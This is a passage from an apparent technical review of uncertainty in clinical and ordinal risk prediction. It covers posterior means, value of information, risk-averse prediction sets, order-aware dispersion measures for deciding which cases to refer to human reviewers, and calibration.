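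The posterior mean gave a higher net benefit than plug-in risks in all 36 combinations of prior, sample size and threshold, though one difference was within simulation noise. With 500 patients and a 2 percent threshold, it raised the average score across priors from 0.0253 to 0.0303. The score is the gain in net benefit over treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is better, divided by the death rate. A perfect model would score about 0.27, so the improvement is small, but using the posterior mean takes almost no extra effort. Under the Jeffreys prior, a mild all-purpose prior, a developer using plug-in risks would need about 327 patients to match the posterior mean from 250. With 1,000 patients, the improvement was never more than 0.0032.

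In 4,500 further simulations with artificial data, the posterior mean did better at low and middle thresholds but slightly worse at the highest, where the score for the smallest samples under the Jeffreys prior fell from 0.090 to 0.081. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the best average result only if the prior matches the populations in which the model will be used. Sadatsafavi and Riley deliberately drew the true coefficients from a distribution that matched none of their priors. A likely cause of the loss is that models fitted to small samples already overestimate high risks, and averaging raises these estimates further if they are below one half.

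Sadatsafavi and Riley also apply models fitted to 500 patients, 27 of whom died, to Sam, a 61-year-old with a heart attack. They take 0.04 as a plausible treatment threshold.

| Prior | Plug-in risk | Posterior mean | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.011 to 0.085 |
| Jeffreys | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| Log-F | 0.036 | 0.040 | 0.014 to 0.090 |
| Gaussian | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.019 to 0.099 |

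Under the Jeffreys and log-F priors, averaging raises Sam's estimated risk from below the threshold to the threshold. But the choice of prior has a larger effect, so a hospital that switches to posterior means also needs to consider its prior. Averaging adds 0.004 to the risk in every row, while replacing the flat prior with the Gaussian one adds 0.012.

Averaging can also lower a small risk. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5 percent. His plug-in risk is 5.1 percent, but the mean of his risk distribution is 4.7 percent, so he should decline. Riley and colleagues obtained the distribution by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data. Its median was 4.3 percent, also below the plug-in risk, so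 the uncertainty was not centred on the plug-in estimate. In that case, Jensen's inequality does not determine whether averaging raises or lowers the risk.

### Whether to find out more

A doctor can often order another test before deciding, and the posterior mean does not show whether the test is worthwhile. Suppose the treatment threshold is 0.25. One patient's risk is known to be 0.30. Another patient's risk is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55, perhaps because the model has seen few similar people. The mean is 0.30 for both, so a doctor who must decide now should treat both. The expected net benefit is 0.05/0.75, or about 0.067, for each.

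Learning the true risk would change nothing for the patient whose risk is certain. For the patient whose risk is uncertain, the doctor would withhold treatment at a risk of 0.05, for a net benefit of 0, and treat at 0.55, for a net benefit of 0.40. The average is 0.20, compared with 0.067 when the doctor decides without learning the risk, so learning it adds about 0.133. For every 100 such patients, this gain is equivalent to treating 13 more people who need it without adding any unnecessary treatment.

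The general formula is

EVPI = E[max(0, NB(π))] − max(0, E[NB(π)])

where EVPI stands for the expected value of perfect information. The first term is the expected result if the doctor learns the risk before choosing, and the second is the result if the doctor chooses now. Manski shows, again by Jensen's inequality, that information about a patient never lowers the best expected welfare, as long as the information itself is free. A real test has a cost and is seldom perfect, so 0.133 is the most that any test of this patient's risk could be worth.

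Researchers use the same calculation to decide whether a model needs more data. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) applies it to the sample used to develop a model, and *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) applies it to the sample used for external validation. In a validation study, the options are to use the model, treat everyone or treat no one, and the EVPI is the expected loss from picking the wrong option because the sample was finite. Although Vickers and colleagues object to confidence intervals, they recommend this kind of analysis. The statistician in their example should take the downtown bus today, but might well collect more journey times before the next trip.

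Knowing a patient's risk is still not the same as knowing what will happen to the patient. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) separates the value of resolving parameter uncertainty from the value of resolving "unexplained heterogeneity", another name for aleatoric uncertainty. For the two patients with a mean risk of 0.30, the values are:

| | Risk certain to be 0.30 | Risk equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55 |
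|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of treating now | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Gain from learning the risk | 0 | 0.133 |
| Further gain from learning the outcome | 0.233 | 0.100 |

Perfect foresight would bring both patients to 0.30, because the doctor would then treat only the 30 percent who need it. For the patient whose risk is certain, only a new predictor, such as a better biomarker, could provide any of this gain. The predictive distribution is the same for both patients, so a user deciding on further tests also needs the posterior distribution of the risk.

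Information has value only if it could change the action, so a wide posterior alone does not make it valuable. Suppose a patient's risk is equally likely to be 0.40 or 0.90. These values are as far apart as 0.05 and 0.55, but both are above the threshold, so learning which is true has no value.

One simple check is to measure how much of the distribution falls on each side of the decision threshold. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) does this with 59,400 risk estimates per patient for each sample size and a threshold of 0.1, which is common in ovarian cancer diagnosis. It defines a patient's "decision uncertainty" as the share of models whose estimates fall on the side with fewer estimates, so the maximum is 0.5. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), which covers optical pulse measurements, also recommends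 calculating the probability that a quantity lies beyond a limit. A clinician who finds that probability too high can repeat the measurement or use a more accurate device.

These shares are easy to understand, but they don't measure how much harm a wrong decision would do. With the threshold at 0.25, a patient whose risk is equally likely to be 0.24 or 0.26 has the maximum decision uncertainty of 0.5, and so does a patient whose risk is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55. But learning the first patient's true risk is worth only 0.007, a twentieth of what it is worth for the second, because treating someone just below the threshold does little harm.

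### Users who want a guarantee

Everything so far assumes a risk-neutral user, who wants the highest average utility. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, asks what information different users need to act optimally. A risk-neutral user needs the probabilities of the possible states of the world, given what the user has observed. Simeone calls this a posterior over states, which is another name for a predictive distribution. If the parameters are unknown, the user needs the posterior predictive distribution instead. With the appropriate distribution, a risk-neutral user can find the best action for any set of actions and any utilities.

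Some users would accept a lower average utility in return for protection against bad results. Simeone models such a user with the value-at-risk, a measure from finance. The value-at-risk of an action at risk level α is the highest utility the action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.10, the user compares actions by the utility each one reaches at least 90 percent of the time.

This user does not need to see the probabilities. A prediction set that contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α is enough, if whoever builds the set chooses it well. The user then follows the max–min rule, which is to find the worst utility of each action over the states in the set, and take the action whose worst utility is highest:

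best action = arg maxₐ min_{s in C} u(s, a)

Here C is the prediction set, and u(s, a) is the utility of action a in state s.

The proof has two steps. First, any set that contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α gives a guarantee, because with at least that probability an action's utility is no lower than its worst utility over the set. Second, one such set gives the best possible guarantee. It contains every state in which the action with the highest value-at-risk achieves at least that value. By the definition of value-at-risk, these states have a total probability of at least 1 − α, so the set qualifies. The action's worst utility over this set is at least its value-at-risk, and by the first step no set can guarantee more.

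A risk-averse service may recommend only one of two films that both have a mean rating of 4. The probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 are 0, 0, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 for the safe film, and 0.15, 0, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.55 for the divisive one. With the utilities from Kiyani and colleagues, recommending either film has an expected utility of 1, so a risk-neutral service recommends both. A risk-averse service with α = 0.10 instead considers the worst utility in a set of ratings that has a probability of at least 0.90. For the safe film, the set {4, 5} has probability 0.95 and a worst utility of 1, so the service recommends it. For the divisive film, any such set must include rating 1, where recommending has a utility of −2, so the service does not recommend it.

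The choice of set matters even for the safe film. The set {3, 4} has the same probability (0.95) and the same size as {4, 5}, but it guarantees a utility of only 0, no better than not recommending the film. A modeller who doesn't know the user's utilities has no reason to prefer {4, 5}.

Kiyani and colleagues first proved the result for a guarantee that holds on average over many cases. They tested their set-based rule on real film ratings and chest X-rays. With α = 0.05, it made 75 percent fewer recommendations of films that users rated 1 or 2 than a risk-neutral rule did, but average utility was 15 percent lower. On the X-rays, the risk-neutral rule selected no action for more than 60 percent of the patients with COVID-19. The set-based rule with α = 0.02 reduced this share to below 10 percent and lowered average utility by less than 5 percent.

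The X-ray result is weak evidence against maximising expected utility with good probabilities, because the model's probabilities may have been poor. Under the utilities that Kiyani and colleagues assigned, taking no action beats ordering more tests only if the model gives "normal" a probability of at least 54 percent. The model must therefore have rated most of the COVID-19 patients as probably healthy. A rule that protects patients from poor probabilities is still useful.

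Value-at-risk can also be less cautious than risk neutrality. Suppose level 5 has a probability of 0.09, missing a level 5 case has a utility of −1,000, and escalating has a utility of −1. Waiting has an expected utility of −90, so a risk-neutral hospital escalates. With α = 0.10, however, the value-at-risk of waiting is 0, because waiting does no harm in 91 percent of cases. The value-at-risk of escalating is −1, so a hospital that uses value-at-risk waits. Simeone acknowledges that value-at-risk limits how often things go wrong but not how badly, and suggests conditional value-at-risk, the average utility over the worst α share of outcomes. This is −900 for waiting, but calculating it requires the tail probabilities, which a prediction set does not contain. On a severity scale that ends in death, a prediction set is a poor substitute for the distribution unless α is well below the probability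 of death that would justify action.

### Users with different or unknown costs

All these shortcuts require the modeller to know something about how the user weighs different errors, and users differ. Someone who considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure has a risk threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2, as *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains. For someone who considers it 19 times as harmful, the threshold is 0.05. Both can apply their own threshold if the model reports the risk, but if it reports only "high risk" or "low risk", its developer has already chosen a threshold for them.

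Official guidance often sets a single risk threshold for everyone. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66 percent. The right threshold depends on how a woman weighs the drug's side effects against the cancer, so no single figure is right for every woman. Dominitz and Manski also show that even a personal threshold can be a poor choice if the form of the model is wrong, because the threshold that would be best with true risks may not be best with the model's estimates.

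Developers can at least check whether a model would help users with different thresholds. A decision curve plots the model's net benefit against the threshold. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest labelling these axes "benefit" and "preference". In one comparison of two prostate cancer models, neither had a higher net benefit than a biopsy for every man with a raised blood marker unless the threshold was above 30 percent. Few men would want their risk of cancer to be that high before having a biopsy.

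Preferences also determine whether more information is worth having. Riley and colleagues imagine two men who each have an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5 percent, with an interval from 0.1 to 10 percent. One, aged 85 with several other illnesses, might decline a biopsy even at a 10 percent risk, so narrowing the interval would not help him decide. The other, a healthy 40-year-old, might want a biopsy at a risk well inside the interval, so a further test could change his decision.

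On an ordered scale, users can differ in which levels matter to them as well as in their thresholds for acting. One hospital may care about level 4 or worse, because its ward cannot treat such patients, and another only about death. If two predictive distributions differ, they differ in at least one tail probability, meaning the probability of a given level or worse. A user whose action depends on that tail, and whose threshold lies between the two values, should act in one case and wait in the other. Any summary that is the same for both distributions will therefore mislead some possible user. A modeller who does not know which tail matters has to report all four tail probabilities of a five-level scale, which is equivalent to reporting the full distribution.

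The best prediction set depends on the utilities of the user who will act on it, so a single set cannot suit every user. Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether one method could serve many risk-averse users with different utilities at once.

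## Which measure of spread shows when to hand a case to a person?

A hospital that receives thousands of predictions a day cannot have someone read every distribution, so it may use selective prediction, in which the model decides the clear cases and passes the rest to specialists. Franc and colleagues describe such a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases the model decides, and its selective risk, which is the average loss on those cases. To run it, the hospital needs a measure of how uncertain each prediction is. If specialists can review a fixed share of cases, only the ranking matters, because they receive the cases ranked most uncertain.

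Recommender systems were an early application of this idea. In *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback*, Koren and Sill predicted a full distribution of ratings for each item instead of a single score, and used it to estimate confidence in each recommendation. On data from Netflix and Yahoo! Music, these estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods.

There are many measures of spread, and they can give different answers about which patient a specialist should see first. Patients A, B and C all have a mean of 3, which makes them convenient for comparing the measures.

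### Measures that ignore the order of the levels

The simplest measure uses only the top-class confidence, the probability of the most probable level. Subtracting it from 1 gives a measure of uncertainty:

u = 1 − max pₖ

The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and 1 minus the margin is again a measure of uncertainty. Shannon entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

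Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is 0 if one level has all the probability and highest if all levels are equally probable. With five levels, the maximum is log 5, or 1.61 nats.

Confidence, margin and entropy don't change when the same probabilities are assigned to different levels. Patient C has probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.45. A patient with 0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0 scores the same on all three measures, although the model gives a 90 percent probability that this patient's level is 2 or 3. Ignoring the order is appropriate for unordered categories, such as types of animal, but on a severity scale it treats uncertainty between neighbouring grades the same as uncertainty between the mildest grade and death.

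### Measures that use the order

Variance is the obvious alternative:

V = Σ pₖ(k − μ)²

where μ is the mean. It is 3.7 for C and only 0.45 for the patient with the rearranged probabilities. But, like the mean, it assumes equal distances if the levels are numbered 1 to 5.

Social scientists had a similar problem when they wanted to measure how far the answers to a survey question agree. Their measures use the running totals Fₖ = p₁ + … + pₖ in place of numbered levels. For a scale with K levels, Leik's measure of dispersion is

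D = 2/(K − 1) × Σ min(Fₖ, 1 − Fₖ)

and a later measure by Blair and Lacy is

D = 4/(K − 1) × Σ Fₖ(1 − Fₖ)

Both sums run from k = 1 to K − 1. Each measure is 0 when one level has all the probability and 1 when the lowest and highest levels have half each.

*Uncertainty quantification in ordinal classification* (Haas and Hüllermeier, 2025) shows that the two measures are special cases of a more general method. A five-level scale can be split into four yes-or-no questions, where question k is whether the level is above k. The answer is "no" with probability Fₖ. The method applies any measure of uncertainty for two outcomes to each question and adds up the results. If that measure is 1 minus the margin, each question contributes 1 − |Fₖ − (1 − Fₖ)| = 2 min(Fₖ, 1 − Fₖ), and the average over the questions is Leik's measure. If it is the variance, Fₖ(1 − Fₖ), the sum is Blair and Lacy's measure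 up to a constant. Entropy gives a third measure, ordinal entropy.

Splitting a scale in this way is an old prediction technique. Frank and Hall trained one two-way classifier for each question and combined the answers into a level. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes an extension that allows a model to abstain. It uses two classifiers for each question, trained with different weights for the two kinds of error, but classifiers trained separately are likely to have boundaries that cross. Haas and Hüllermeier avoid this because they compute all the running totals from one distribution.

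The measures have these values for the three patients:

| Measure | A | B | C | Most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − top-class confidence | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 | B |
| 1 − margin | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 | C |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.64 | 1.57 | 1.02 | B |
| Variance | 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 | C |
| Leik | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.95 | C |
| Blair and Lacy | 0.18 | 0.775 | 0.995 | C |
| Ordinal entropy (nats) | 0.65 | 2.30 | 2.76 | C |

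A hospital with time to review only one patient would choose B if it used confidence or entropy, and C if it used any measure that takes the order of the levels into account. The margin also ranks C first, but only because C's two highest probabilities are tied, and it would do the same if the tied levels were next to each other.

### The loss behind each measure

Most of these measures are expected losses. 1 minus the top-class confidence is the probability that the mode is wrong, and the variance is the expected squared error of the mean. Entropy is the expected log loss, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true level.

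Leik's measure belongs to the median. The number of levels by which the median misses is the number of splits that lie between it and the true level. For a split below the median, the true level is on the wrong side with probability Fₖ, which is less than one half. For any other split, that probability is 1 − Fₖ, which is at most one half. Adding these up gives

E|Y − median| = Σ min(Fₖ, 1 − Fₖ)

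so Leik's measure is the expected absolute error of the median, multiplied by 2/(K − 1). Haas and Hüllermeier remark that the two quantities gave identical results in all their experiments, and this identity explains why. It also gives the measure a practical threshold. If a review costs as much as an error of half a level, a hospital with a five-level scale should review every case with a Leik dispersion above 0.25.

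Blair and Lacy's measure suits a user who wants the whole distribution to be good, and not only one report. A standard penalty for a distribution on an ordered scale is the ranked probability score, which takes the squared difference between each Fₖ and the truth (1 if the outcome is at or below level k, and 0 if it is above) and adds these up. If the probabilities are correct, the expected penalty at split k is

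Fₖ(1 − Fₖ)² + (1 − Fₖ)Fₖ² = Fₖ(1 − Fₖ)

which is the corresponding term in Blair and Lacy's sum. Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, studied the continuous version of this score. They prove that if a forecaster may abstain on a fixed share of cases, the best rule is to abstain where the expected score of a correct forecast, its "entropy function", is above a threshold. On an ordered scale with equally weighted steps, that amounts to ranking cases by Blair and Lacy's measure.

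Choosing a measure of spread means choosing a loss function, and if the probabilities are correct, no other ranking does better for that loss. A specialist with time for only one of the three patients should review C to keep the average absolute error low. But if only exact predictions count, reviewing B is better, because the remaining predictions are wrong 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent after reviewing C.

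Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that the best measure of uncertainty depends on the task. For selective prediction, they recommend the measure built from the same loss as the task. In their experiments on choosing which new cases to label for training, a measure of epistemic uncertainty based on zero-one loss consistently did best.

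A model that outputs only a level gives the user no distribution from which to compute these measures. Franc and colleagues offer two ways to train a second model to rank cases instead. One trains it to predict the first model's loss. The other trains it by minimising a loss function that closely approximates the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Both would recover the best ranking with unlimited data and a flexible enough second model. However, the ranking applies to only one particular loss, and the user still cannot see the tails of the distribution.

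### Equal distances by another route

Haas and Hüllermeier see it as an advantage that Leik's measure and Blair and Lacy's measure don't assume equal distances between levels. This is true in one sense, because relabelling the levels with unequal steps changes the variance but neither of these measures, whose formulas don't use the labels.

However, Leik's measure still treats every step between levels as equally important, because it gives each split the same weight in the sum and equals an average error counted in levels. A patient who is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 3 has a Leik dispersion of 0.50, while one who is equally likely to be at level 4 or level 5 has a dispersion of 0.25. If level 5 is death, many doctors would worry more about leaving the second prediction unresolved.

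A user who knows how much each step matters can put a weight on each split. Haas and Hüllermeier mention weighted sums and suggest weighting the first and last splits more heavily when errors about the extreme levels are most serious, but they test only equal weights. With Leik's version, the weighted sum is the expected error of the median, measured in the user's values. If the step from 4 to 5 matters five times as much as each of the others, the weighted sums for the two patients are 1.0 and 2.5, so the second patient is reviewed first. On the stroke disability scale, the weights could be the measured differences in quality of life between adjacent levels.

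### Is an even split the greatest uncertainty?

Haas and Hüllermeier also argue for the order-aware measures from general principles. They take three axioms from work on survey agreement by Aeppli and Ruedin and add two of their own. Restated for a measure of dispersion scaled from 0 to 1, the axioms are:

1. The measure is 1 if, and only if, the two extreme levels have probability one half each.
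2. The measure is 0 if, and only if, one level has all the probability.
3. A uniform distribution has a value strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the measure.
5. Reversing the scale leaves the measure unchanged, but other rearrangements of the probabilities may change it.

Rescaled variance, Leik's measure, Blair and Lacy's measure, and ordinal entropy satisfy all five criteria. Confidence, margin and entropy fail the first, third and fifth.

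The first axiom is the contestable one. Compare an even split between the two ends with a uniform distribution over five levels:

| | Even split | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the best single guess is wrong | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Expected absolute error of the median | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Variance | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.69 | 1.61 |

A user who fears large errors has more reason to worry about the even split than about the uniform distribution. But the even split rules out three of the five levels, so one well-chosen yes-or-no test would identify the correct level. No single yes-or-no test could guarantee that under the uniform distribution. Someone who is rewarded for exact predictions, or who wants to know how much information is missing, therefore has good reason to call the uniform distribution more uncertain. The axiom depends on a judgement about which errors matter. That judgement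 is sensible on most severity scales, but it does not follow from the order of the levels alone.

Under the fifth axiom, a patient with probabilities 0.30, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15 has the same dispersion as a patient with those probabilities in reverse, although the chance of death is 15 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second. A measure that satisfies the axiom can help the hospital decide whom to review, but the hospital also needs the tail probability to decide whom to escalate.

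### Testing the measures on 23 datasets

A model's probabilities are estimates, so theory alone can't settle which ranking is best for each loss. Haas and Hüllermeier therefore compared fourteen measures on 23 standard datasets, covering topics such as heart disease, obesity and wine quality. The datasets had 3 to 10 ordered levels and between 74 and 4,898 cases. The model used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it. They trained it with cross-entropy because losses designed for ordered levels can distort the shape of the distribution. They used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing each dataset into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

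They scored each measure by its prediction rejection ratio. Suppose a person takes over the test cases one at a time, starting with those the measure ranks as most uncertain, and always answers correctly. The average error over all the cases falls as the person takes more of them. It falls along a straight line on average if the order is random, and as fast as possible if the order is perfect, with the worst errors first. The ratio is the area between the random line and the measure's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect-order curve. A ratio of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative ratio means worse than chance.

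For example, suppose four predictions miss by 3, 1, 0 and 0 levels, so the average error is 1. In the perfect order, the average falls to 0.25 after the first case is handed over and to 0 after the second. A measure that puts the one-level miss first gives 0.75 and then 0. If straight lines join the points, the areas between the random line and these two curves are 0.3125 and 0.1875, so the ratio is 0.6. If only exact hits count, the two misses are equally bad and the same order has a ratio of 1.

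Even a model with exact probabilities would normally score below 1, because the perfect order uses the outcomes themselves. A low ratio may therefore reflect noisy outcomes rather than a bad measure. The ratio also averages over every share of cases reviewed, from none to all, while a hospital might review only a tenth of its cases.

Haas and Hüllermeier assessed predictions by exact hits, absolute error and squared error, using the point prediction that suits each. When they combined all three, the best group contained only measures that use the order of the outcomes, and these did significantly better than confidence, margin and entropy. On the size of errors alone, variance and the closely related expected squared error came first. Variance had a higher ratio than entropy on 19 of the 23 datasets for absolute error and on 18 for squared error. Some gaps were large. On data on computer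 processor performance, the ratio for squared error was 0.75 with variance and 0.57 with confidence.

On exact hits, distance from unimodality did worst, and there was no significant difference between the other measures. Distance from unimodality measures how far the probabilities rise again after falling away from the main peak. It is 0 for every distribution with a single peak, however wide, so it cannot rank the many cases where the model's distribution has only one peak.

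The tie on exact hits is a little surprising, because top-class confidence determines the expected loss for exact hits and should give the best ranking. The tie may arise because the estimated top probability is unreliable on small datasets and probability on distant levels is a further sign of a hard case, but the experiments do not test this.

On some datasets the order-aware measures lost:

| Dataset and type of error | Confidence | Margin | Entropy | Variance | Leik | Blair and Lacy |
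|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, exact hits | 0.171 | 0.206 | 0.138 | 0.047 | 0.131 | 0.101 |
| ERA, squared error | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.009 | −0.002 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| CMC, exact hits | 0.314 | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0.285 | 0.277 |
| CMC, squared error | 0.031 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 0.141 | 0.081 | 0.089 |
| Stocks, all three types | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.678 | 0.681 | 0.680 |

On ERA, a dataset with nine levels, variance did badly even on squared error, the loss it is meant for, although no measure did much better than chance there. CMC shows the trade-off within one dataset, since variance was the worst measure in the table on exact hits and the best on squared error. On the stocks data, all the measures were almost equal. The ratios there are the same for all three types of error, presumably because the model never missed by more than one level, which would make every error the same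 size.

Differences on single datasets are weak evidence. On the smallest dataset, which has 74 cases and ten outcome levels, the ratio for entropy on exact hits averaged 0.18 across the ten test parts, with a standard deviation of 0.56. The pattern across datasets is more convincing, and Haas and Hüllermeier found much the same pattern when they replaced the trees with a neural network.

However, these tests cannot show whether it is reasonable to treat the levels as equally spaced, because variance, absolute error and squared error all do so. A fairer test would score the errors using values collected from patients or doctors.

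### A car maker's goodwill claims

The same study includes an application to car repair claims. When a car breaks down after its warranty has expired, the owner can ask the manufacturer to contribute to the repair bill as goodwill. Experts set the contribution at 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten. Haas and Hüllermeier trained boosted trees to predict these decisions for parts and for labour in seven national markets, with between 7,636 and 174,008 claims each, and tested them on the most recent fifth of the claims. Haas works for BMW.

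Most of the decisions were either 0 or 100 percent, so predictions like that for patient C, with most of the probability at the two ends, are much more plausible here than in the standard datasets. The average ratios show a clear trade-off:

| Measure | Exact hits | Absolute and squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| Entropy | 0.711 | 0.609 |
| Leik | 0.682 | 0.659 |
| Blair and Lacy | 0.677 | 0.663 |
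| Ordinal entropy | 0.670 | 0.668 |
| Variance | 0.633 | 0.673 |

Confidence was the best measure for exact hits and variance was the best for the size of errors, as the theory predicts. The other order-aware measures did almost as well as variance on the size of errors and better on exact hits, so Haas and Hüllermeier recommend them for users who care about both. The trade-off was largest for parts claims in one market, where replacing confidence with variance lowered the ratio for exact hits from 0.60 to 0.47 and raised the ratio for squared error from 0.43 to 0.62.

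In another market, the model was 82 percent accurate on parts claims, with an average error of 9.4 percentage points. Handing the fifth of claims with the highest Blair and Lacy dispersion to a person raised accuracy on the rest to 90 percent and cut the average error to 4.2 points.

Some of the published figures look wrong. Two of the seven markets have the same number of claims, 9,127, and identical results in every row, so the study probably covers six markets. In the market with 82 percent accuracy, the reported overpayment on parts roughly doubles, from 53,778 to 113,479, when the first tenth of claims goes to people, although removing claims cannot increase a simple sum of overpayments. Neither problem affects the general trade-off, which appears in most of the other markets, but the cost figures are poor evidence about savings.

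Nobody knows the right answer to a goodwill claim. Haas (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Prescriptive Analytics for Automating Expert Ratings*, explains that the data contain past expert decisions but not their outcomes. An "error" is therefore a disagreement with what one expert decided, and the spread partly reflects how inconsistently experts treat similar claims. Haas treats high confidence as a sign that experts agreed, but warns that it is only a proxy for a good decision, especially if the experts were not independent. This weakens the assumption that the person who takes over is always correct. If a distribution is split between 0 and 100 percent because half the experts refuse such claims and half pay in full, passing the claim to one more expert may not lead to a better decision.

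Variance assumes that the levels are equally spaced, and that assumption does hold here. The levels are percentages of a bill, so the steps between them are equal in money.

### Separating noise from lack of knowledge

In a follow-up study, Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, extend the method of yes-or-no questions to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which the five probabilities alone cannot do. They train an ensemble of M models, which stands in for draws from the posterior, and compute the running totals for each one. Let u be the measure of uncertainty for a yes-or-no question. Then

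total = Σₖ u(average of Fₖ over the models)

aleatoric = Σₖ (average of u(Fₖ) over the models)

epistemic = total − aleatoric

The aleatoric part is the uncertainty that remains, averaged over the models, when we assume one of them is correct. If u is the variance, Fₖ(1 − Fₖ), the epistemic part simplifies to the variance of Fₖ across the models, summed over the splits, which measures how much the models disagree about the tail probabilities.

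Patient C's distribution could come from two models that each give levels 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.45. The total is then 0.995, all of it aleatoric. The same distribution could also be the average of one model that gives 0.90 and 0.10 to levels 1 and 2 and another that gives 0.10 and 0.90 to levels 4 and 5. The total is still 0.995, but 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.905 is epistemic. More training data might resolve the models' disagreement in the second case but would not help in the first.

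Ordinary variance also divides into two parts, and the result for the two disagreeing models is similar: 3.61 of the total 3.7 is epistemic. But the epistemic part depends only on the models' means. Suppose one model gives level 3 a probability of 1, and another gives levels 1 and 5 a probability of one half each. Both means are 3, so the epistemic part of the variance is 0, even though the models give no probability to any of the same levels. The epistemic part calculated from the yes-or-no questions is 0.25.

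The choice of measure also mattered in an earlier study of eye scans. *Uncertainty-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning for Reliable Classification* (de Vente, van Ginneken and colleagues, 2023) used an ensemble of five networks to predict five stages of macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. It used uncertainty to reduce the influence of corrupted slices of a scan, such as those taken while the patient blinked. The study tested ordinal entropy and an "ordinal variance", which was the variance of the models' means and so had the weakness just described. On 1,184 scans from a different manufacturer's machine, agreement with the human graders (weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.643 with ordinal entropy, 0.617 with ordinary entropy and 0.615 with ordinal variance. On the 33 scans with blinking artefacts, ordinary entropy did slightly better than ordinal entropy (0.732 against 0.708),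 but the difference means little with so few scans.

Haas and Hüllermeier tested their method on the same 23 datasets with ensembles of ten boosted-tree models. For total uncertainty, the natural measure for deciding when to hand over a case, the order-aware measures did not differ significantly from the others. Differences appeared when they tested aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. With aleatoric uncertainty, the version based on variances of yes-or-no questions ranked cases significantly better than the rest on exact hits and absolute error combined. With epistemic uncertainty, that version and ordinary variance tied for best.

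The order-aware measures had their clearest advantage when the total, aleatoric and epistemic results were pooled. They did significantly better on absolute error, but no measure did significantly better on exact hits. Haas and Hüllermeier observe that the three kinds of uncertainty produce highly correlated curves, so the pooled result exaggerates the evidence. For a hospital that averages an ensemble and ranks cases by total uncertainty, the choice between measures seems to matter less than the first study suggested.

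Neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part of the uncertainty is always the better guide to errors. On abalone data, with variance as the measure, the aleatoric part did better, with a ratio for exact hits of 0.295 against 0.128 for the epistemic part. On white wine data, with entropy as the measure, the epistemic part did better, at 0.444 against 0.368.

Epistemic uncertainty can also help recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data. To test this, Haas and Hüllermeier mixed each test set with an equal number of cases built from an unrelated dataset and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for the foreign cases. Entropy-based measures did better than variance-based ones, and the version of entropy that uses the order of the outcomes did best. Hofman and colleagues likewise found that the usual entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs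 best. A hospital that wants to catch both unfamiliar patients and large errors may therefore need a separate measure for each.

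## How can one check that the stated spread is right?

The hospital escalated patient B because the model gave level 5 a probability of 20 percent. If only one in a hundred patients like B reaches level 5, the escalation was a mistake. A full distribution can mislead as badly as a point prediction if its probabilities are wrong, and most of the reasoning so far has assumed that they are right. One outcome cannot show whether the probabilities are right, because a patient can reach level 5 whether the probability was 20 percent or 1 percent. Any check has to compare many predictions with many outcomes.

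### Calibrated but uninformative

A model is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts. For a whole distribution, this means that among all patients given the same five probabilities, the share who turn out to be at each level equals the probability of that level. This must hold for every distribution the model gives. Simeone calls this distribution calibration. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call it auto-calibration and describe it as the strongest form of calibration that involves only forecasts and outcomes.

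Simeone proves that if a model is calibrated, a user who takes the action with the highest expected utility does at least as well, on average, as anyone else who sees only the model's output. The user also gets, on average, the utility they expect.

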